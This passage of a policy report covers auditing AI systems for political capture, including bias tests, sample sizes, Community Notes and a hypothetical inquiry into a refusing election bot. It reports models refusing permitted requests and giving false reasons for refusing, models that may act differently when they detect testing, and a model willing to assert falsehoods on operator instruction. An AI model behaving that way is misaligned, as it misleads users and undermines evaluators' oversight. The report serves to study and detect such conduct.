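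Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34 percent of these for the restrictive places and 14 percent for the others, but the rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-5.2 refused at about the same rate for both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent for the restrictive places and 16 percent for the others, while Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent for the restrictive places and none for the others.

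Repeating the same request with different names also showed that some of the models' explanations for refusing were false, which no single refusal would have shown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader," but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The Board could not tell whether the training data, the post-training or a deliberate restriction was responsible. The results for Taiwan make a purely legal explanation less likely. Taiwan has no enforced law against such criticism, but Claude Opus 4.1 still refused 82.5 percent of the flyers and limericks about it, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

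When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models did not refuse more often for restrictive governments than for permissive ones, but they more often advised against protesting under the restrictive ones. This advice may reflect the danger of protesting rather than flattery. The model's written reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent for the permissive places, and protesting in Saudi Arabia is more dangerous than protesting in Chile.

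The study's method is strong. The software that sorted refusals agreed with human labels 97 percent of the time on a separate sample of 390 answers. The report appears to contain an error, because its table on Taiwan matches the figures in the text only if the Gemini rows are swapped with the DeepSeek rows, and the two GPT rows with each other. A larger limit is that the study tested flyers rather than factual answers. The Board also tested the underlying models in English, from an Australian address, with its own system prompt and with the cloud providers' filters turned off, so users of the companies' chatbots may get different results. Meta funds the Board, but Meta's own model did not perform especially well.

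### How Anthropic and OpenAI test themselves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American topics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favor of a Democratic health policy and the other for one in favor of a Republican policy. A Claude model then judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

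Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The improvement came from requests for funny political stories and for attempts to persuade the user, so it reveals little about factual answers. More important for capture, the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A model can therefore score almost perfectly with no system prompt and still repeat an operator's falsehood, so outsiders should test the finished product.

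OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test covering about 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. These October 2025 figures appear to be the latest OpenAI has published from this test.

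OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. The share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. ChatGPT received roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.01 percent would be about 250,000 responses a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the questions, defined fairness and supplied the grader for a test of their own products. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so a skeptic can rerun its test with another grader. Neither test is designed to catch a company that wants to mislead. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, although the choice of sources is one of the easiest ways to steer an answer.

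### Tests by people without a model to sell

In September 2026, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots questions about American elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited a partisan website made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer included a warning. NewsGuard profits from concern about bad sources, but anybody can check a citation. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller method, tested on four assistants with 100 claims, that checks both whether the cited site is credible and whether it supports the answer. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that the mix of sources in its fact-checking study leaned left, even though nearly 99 percent of them were credible.

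The wording of a test can greatly exaggerate a slant. In the Convovo study of American races, Grok nearly always chose the Republican, and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers. But the researchers had instructed both to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides," according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Under that instruction, a model with a very slight preference could pick the same party every time, so the result shows which way each model leans but not how strongly.

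A Swedish test that let the models write more freely found much less slant. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and compared the 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. Texts from the other five, including the GPT model, were usually near the middle of Swedish politics.

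Another approach is to ask the public. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Agreement between rival parties is good evidence about tone. But Westwood told a Hoover Institution conference that neutrality is "a moving target," because users' judgments depend on their own politics and on the topic. For a truth source, perceived slant is a useful warning but weak evidence of bias, since many people would see a slant in a correct answer about who won the 2020 election.

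### How many questions a test needs

Suppose BallotDesk answers 95 percent of factual questions correctly, and the university wants to notice if this falls to 85 percent. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed (5 percent significance) and should catch a real fall 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of questions needed each time is roughly

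n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. The brackets contain 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, and the difference squared is 0.01, so n is 137. A slightly more careful formula gives 141. The university therefore needs about 140 questions before the change and 140 after it. One student could put these to BallotDesk in a day, but detecting a smaller change would take far more questions.

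| Fall in correct answers | Questions needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 |

A minister would probably want to change the answers on only one subject. If the test covers 14 topics equally, and correct answers fall from 95 to 85 percent on the voter register but stay the same on the other topics, the overall rate drops by only 0.7 percentage points. The university would need about 16,000 questions each time it ran the test to detect that overall drop.

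It could test each topic separately, with 140 questions apiece. But 14 tests have a 51 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold would fix that, but it requires about 250 questions per topic, or 3,500 in all. Nobody can write 250 different questions about one audit, and asking the same question 250 times doesn't help, because the answers will mostly resemble each other. The Oversight Board, for example, collected thousands of answers but covered only ten places. It estimated that the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. Because it covered so few places, the margin of error runs from 2.75 to 27.

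Asking the same question repeatedly works when the tester already suspects that its answer has changed. If BallotDesk reported the duplicate voters in 20 out of 20 attempts last month and in 12 out of 20 today, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 300 tests. The fixed list should therefore contain the specific questions whose answers powerful people would most like to change. The test would probably miss a change to a question that isn't on the list, or a shift in emphasis that leaves every fact correct.

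### Objections to outside tests

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and perfect neutrality is probably impossible. The Swedish researchers measured answers against the parties' positions, but if all the parties moved right, the same answers would look more left-wing. A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring change. Nobody has to agree on the ideal answer about the audit to see that BallotDesk gave one answer in March and another in April, after the minister complained. This doesn't help with a system that was slanted from its first day. In that case, the tester has to rely on public records and on differences between the parties.

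Paired prompts can also penalize a system for a correct answer. If one party's candidate lost and the other's won, a system should treat their claims of victory differently, but a grader looking for equal depth and warmth would mark it down. The best way to avoid this is to put the evidence in the prompt. The two BallotDesk prompts about 12,000 duplicate voters describe the same audit and differ only in the party, so a difference in the answers can't be due to the facts. Where the evidence is unequal, the tester should drop the pair and compare the answer with the record.

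Most large tests use AI graders, which may be slanted themselves. Anthropic's main grader and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of its prompt pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But two models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a bias. Graders can also interpret the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to polite answers that ignored the request. A tester can check a grader for slant by swapping the party names in an answer and seeing whether the score changes. People from different parties should also grade a random sample without knowing which system wrote the answers. Since even professional fact-checkers often disagree, the tester should publish the disputed cases.

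A system may behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only then, which researchers exposed by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models might do something similar without anyone having programmed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that awareness of being tested limits what its safety results can prove. An operator could also recognize the university's account. To check for both problems, volunteers can send questions that real users have asked, from ordinary accounts at ordinary times, and submit the answers for comparison with the official test. A slant that appears only in the volunteers' answers would be very strong evidence of deliberate deception.

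With personalization, there may be no single set of answers to test. The Algorithms+Elections Project handled this well in its study of ChatGPT's memory by having participants ask every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT varies by chance, and the researchers measured the effect of memory against that. Personalized answers differed by an extra 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of the slant was in what the answers emphasized. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate.

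Field studies like this are slow, and people who volunteer their accounts may not be typical. Researchers also can't go back and ask last year's users what they saw. BallotDesk can avoid the problem by keeping no accounts and no memory of past conversations.

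## Keeping alternatives, and acting when capture is suspected

A test that reveals a slant helps people only if they can turn to another source while someone fixes the slanted one. Having that alternative depends partly on how much authority governments and institutions chose, much earlier, to give any AI system.

### Whether an AI system should have the last word

One option is to trust no single system and let many compete. Mattox and Krosse argue that public rankings would push AI developers toward truthfulness. They point to a ranking of free speech at American colleges, where the top score rose from 64 percent in 2020 to nearly 80 percent in 2026. Competition also lets people compare sources. Argentines could discount INDEC's price index because private estimates existed.

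But users may pick the system that agrees with them. Republicans already favor Grok for fact-checks and Democrats favor Perplexity, and a firm whose customers mostly support one party could lose money by contradicting that party.

Rival systems can also make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user believes the answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are unrelated, the user is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each system's errors come from a source that all three share, the figure is 5.8 percent, and if they share every error, it is 10 percent.

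Alternative sources sometimes share material. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that some Grokipedia articles contained text identical to Wikipedia's, and that others cited conversations with Grok. Someone who checks Grok against Grokipedia may therefore be checking Grok against itself. Wack and Warren used Perplexity to evaluate a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Among the claims it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. They may have agreed because both were right or because both drew on the same pages.

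The case for one trusted public source is that auditing one system thoroughly costs less than auditing twenty, everyone gets the same answer, and voters know whom to blame for a bad one. A public service can also cover languages with too few speakers to bring in much revenue. The danger is that a government then has to capture only one system, and users have no second source whose answers might make them suspicious.

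Courts, statistical offices and editors could instead keep the final say, with AI systems only reporting their decisions. These institutions publish reasons, accept appeals or corrections, and name who made each decision. But they are slow, they have never ruled on most of what people ask, and governments can capture them too, as happened at Argentina's statistical office, INDEC, whose price index became reliable again only after an election.

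For settled facts, it is probably safest to treat the record as the authority and let several AI systems read it. The certified count should be the reason people believe a candidate won, never BallotDesk, and a rival system should be able to read the same dated copy of the count. Where no institution has ruled, as with last night's war video, an AI system can offer a verdict, but nobody should treat it as final.

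### Fallbacks that already exist

An open-weight model is the easiest fallback to protect, because anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it for years, and the developer can't change that copy. But published weights don't show what a model was trained on. Schneier and Sanders complain that Meta calls its Llama models open while keeping the training data secret. They prefer projects such as BLOOM, which a research collaboration built in 2022 with public computing power, and SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages.

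Switzerland's Apertus is more open than most models. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. An outsider with enough computing power could in principle repeat the training and compare the results. Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models, though this matters less for answering questions from an audit report. Its public funders could stop paying for new versions, but they couldn't withdraw the copies people already have.

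Open-weight models can still be biased. DeepSeek's, for example, lean toward the Chinese government, so an institution should test its fallback as strictly as its main system.

Human fact-checkers are slower but effective. Glauser describes a 2023 study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent. Cameron Martel, who led the study, suggests that AI systems should refer breaking news and other claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. Someone would have to keep paying those fact-checkers, and Meta has already stopped paying outside ones in the United States.

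### What AI did to Community Notes

Meta replaced those fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, that uses the same open-source algorithm. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and the algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes the system hard for one faction to control, but it also keeps many notes from appearing, about 90 percent according to Indicator. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) warn in *The trust-consensus paradox* that the method has trouble with polarizing topics. A note stating a well-documented election result might never appear if one party's supporters refuse to rate it helpful.

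Participation in Community Notes seems to have fallen after Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the trend from the three months before to project the three months after, and Indicator reports that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and the program was already declining slowly. Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a displayed note, and concluded that the two systems mostly run in parallel. But they compared posts, so their study can't show whether volunteers in general lost interest.

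The two systems also serve different purposes. In the same study, the typical Grok reply came within three minutes of the request, but only 44 people saw it. The first note displayed on a post typically took 21 hours to appear, but everyone who saw the post after that could read it.

Since September 2025, AI has also been writing the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Outsiders can register their own AI note writers, but SpaceXAI also develops Grok, and its own writer, which uses two Grok models, produced 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent in a year. The R Street Institute (2026) calculated that each successful AI correction took 304 volunteer ratings, compared with 908 for a human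 one.

Volunteers' ratings still decide which notes appear, and 30 percent of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, but 42 percent had only AI notes. If Grok's note writer began to avoid a subject, such as its owner's companies, volunteers would have to notice the gap and fill it. The company has published the writer's software and prompts, so outsiders could find an instruction to avoid a subject, but they would have more trouble finding avoidance that came from training.

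Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. The researchers used X's public scoring code to trace this to a setting that allows only notes calling a post misleading to appear. X's guide states the same rule, so this was a policy, not a fault or a secret order.

### How a source becomes hard to replace

People can come to depend on an early, accurate source so heavily that they keep using it after they stop trusting it. LIBOR lasted 12 years after the Barclays fine, largely because so many contracts referred to it. Agencies could come to depend on an AI truth source in a similar way if they name it in their rules, build software around it and let go of the staff who used to look things up.

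Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) worry particularly about the loss of skill. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, they warn that people may stop critically reviewing what AI systems produce, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. A good record also makes a source more valuable to capture, because users who have found it right for ten years have little reason to keep checking it.

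The worry is weaker for individuals, who can switch chatbots in a minute. Institutions can address it by regularly working without the system they rely on. BallotDesk's contract could forbid other agencies from naming BallotDesk as the only accepted evidence, and require the service to run on its fallback model for one day every three months. Commission staff could answer 50 questions by hand each month. These exercises would cost some money and produce a few worse answers, but they would show whether the fallback works before anyone needs it.

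### Opening an inquiry

Some signs should start an inquiry automatically. They include a changed or missing answer on a settled fact, refusals that fall mainly on one party, a system that doesn't match its published hash, an operator ending an auditor's access, and the resignation of the person who approves changes. An owner can steer a system without leaving any of these signs, so the board that judges BallotDesk's answers should also open one inquiry a year at random.

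The alarm threshold should account for the number of questions checked. A fall from 20 correct answers out of 20 to 12 out of 20 is strong evidence on a single question, but a service that checks 300 questions every morning could raise a false alarm every day with that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 8 correct answers or fewer would reduce false alarms to roughly one every ten weeks, and an immediate second run would identify most of those.

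The judging board, the current auditor and a quarter of the legislature should each be able to call an inquiry. The interior minister may complain like anyone else, but shouldn't be able to start an inquiry alone, because a minister could use repeated inquiries to harass the staff.

When the inquiry begins, the operator should stop all changes and save the model version, system prompt, filters, documents, stored answers and access records, and the auditor should take a copy. A live service can keep running during such a freeze. Miller and colleagues paused updates to their note writer's code, settings, models and feeds for 28 days just to measure it. The auditor then reruns earlier tests on the saved version and the one before it.

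The board should notify the public within an hour or two, but say only what it knows. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft Community Note that wrongly identified a protest video. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. A leaked suspicion about BallotDesk could spread the same way, so the notice should link to the certified record and not guess at a cause.

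Rollback to the last version that passed its tests shouldn't wait for the inquiry to end. If the rollback fails, or if the operator withholds records, the board should suspend the system's official use. Other agencies would then have to stop relying on its answers, and the public would see a warning and a link to the documents.

### Appeals against single answers

Most wrong answers don't justify an inquiry, but the people they affect need a way to challenge them. If BallotDesk wrongly says a candidate has been disqualified, its staff should reply to the candidate's complaint within two days, or within four hours during a campaign. If the staff refuse to correct the answer, the candidate can take the complaint to the judging board.

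Grokipedia shows why there must be a consequence for missing the deadline. According to Lawfare, it originally decided a typical suggested edit in about three minutes. It stopped reviewing suggestions in April 2026, but people kept submitting about 216 a week on the pages studied, and the backlog there reached 13,002. At BallotDesk, any appeal not decided by its deadline should go to the board automatically.

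The board could use a panel of citizens to judge disputed evidence. Research by Martel and colleagues, which Glauser summarizes, found that Americans could trust lay juries as much as experts if the juries were large, discussed the case and represented the parties equally. But a trusted jury can still be wrong, and no jury should vote on a certified count. BallotDesk should also publish every appeal from an official, so that officials can't use appeals to pressure staff privately.

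### The law on AI whistleblowers

An inquiry may depend on an employee who saw the order. US federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it has no equivalent for private AI staff, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

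Even government employees may have to fight their own agency to expose a flawed AI tool. In *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, Santiago (2026) reports on a man whose data showed that the tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog and then let him go.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend similar protection to private AI workers. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill since it went to committee in May 2025. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not finished the defense bill by early December.

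California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a "catastrophic risk." The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or loss of control. The law leaves out contractors and caps the state's fine for retaliation at $10,000, although a whistleblower can also sue. New York protects reports of danger more broadly, and in September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to use an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026.

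None of these rules fits capture well. An engineer whose boss orders a flattering answer about the owner would struggle to show that the order endangers public health or risks a catastrophe. But California also protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to the government. A legislature could use that kind of general protection by writing BallotDesk's mandate and a ban on secret instructions into law. An order to slant an answer would then be illegal, and employees who reported it would be protected. The law should also cover contractors, since a contractor runs the system.

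### A refusal, hour by hour

Suppose the Greens, who govern BallotDesk's country, lost the capital's mayoral election last spring by 9,000 votes. On Tuesday, BallotDesk named the winner in all 20 of its morning tests.

At 8:00 a.m. on Wednesday, it names the winner in only 3 of 20 replies and says it can't discuss politics in the other 17. If nothing had changed, the odds of such a gap would be less than one in ten million. A second run gives almost the same result. By 8:20 the judging board has opened an inquiry, and the contractor and the cloud company have frozen and copied everything. At 9:00 the board publishes a short notice with a link to the certified count.

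At 9:15 the auditor starts asking related questions. BallotDesk still names the mayor of the second city, where the Greens won, so it isn't withholding all election results. The output filter could be blocking the capital's new mayor innocently, because he or she shares a surname with a poll worker whose address the filter protects. But BallotDesk answers questions about a third person with that surname. The auditor also rules out old stored answers, one of the innocent explanations for America.gov's behavior, by clearing them and asking again.

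At 10:00 the contractor restores Tuesday's complete version, and all 20 answers are correct. Users have gone at least two hours without a reliable answer, but the inquiry can continue on the saved copy, where the auditor swaps one component at a time. Tuesday's system refuses with Wednesday's filter, and Wednesday's system answers with Tuesday's filter, so the filter is responsible for the refusals.

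By noon, the cloud company's records show that an engineer at the contractor added a rule at 11:52 p.m. on Tuesday, with one approval instead of two. The public log has no entry for the rule, but that proves little by itself because staff have 24 hours to log an emergency fix. The board must now decide among three explanations.

| Evidence | Policy choice | Fault | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published in advance, with a reason | None | None, or a reason that internal messages contradict |
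| What the system refuses | The same subject for every party | Whatever shares a technical feature, such as a name | Whatever embarrasses one party or owner |
| Origin | The people entitled to decide | A mistaken edit or an outage | A request made for an official, owner or funder |
| Reaction to a rollback | The operator defends the policy openly | Staff welcome it and fix the cause | Someone resists it or tries again |

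A policy of refusing to answer election questions can be reasonable. New York's attorney general tested chatbots on where, when and how to vote and found frequent errors, according to Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*. An operator might therefore send all such questions to an official page. But BallotDesk announced no such policy, and under its mandate it may not refuse to give a certified result.

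Fault is harder to rule out, because a careless edit can affect just one party by accident. At 2:00 p.m. the engineer tells the auditor that her manager asked for the rule. The manager says he wanted to block abuse aimed at the mayor and wrote the request too broadly. His account is plausible, and without further evidence the board should record the cause as unexplained.

At 4:00 p.m. the auditor finds a message that the minister's adviser sent the manager on Tuesday evening, asking whether BallotDesk could "stay off the capital result" until the party congress. This is capture, whether or not the minister knew. The board asks the adviser for a reply and publishes both at 6:00 p.m. The board keeps BallotDesk in official use because the restored version works and the contractor opened its records. From that evening, though, every new filter rule needs a signature from the commission's protected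 staff.
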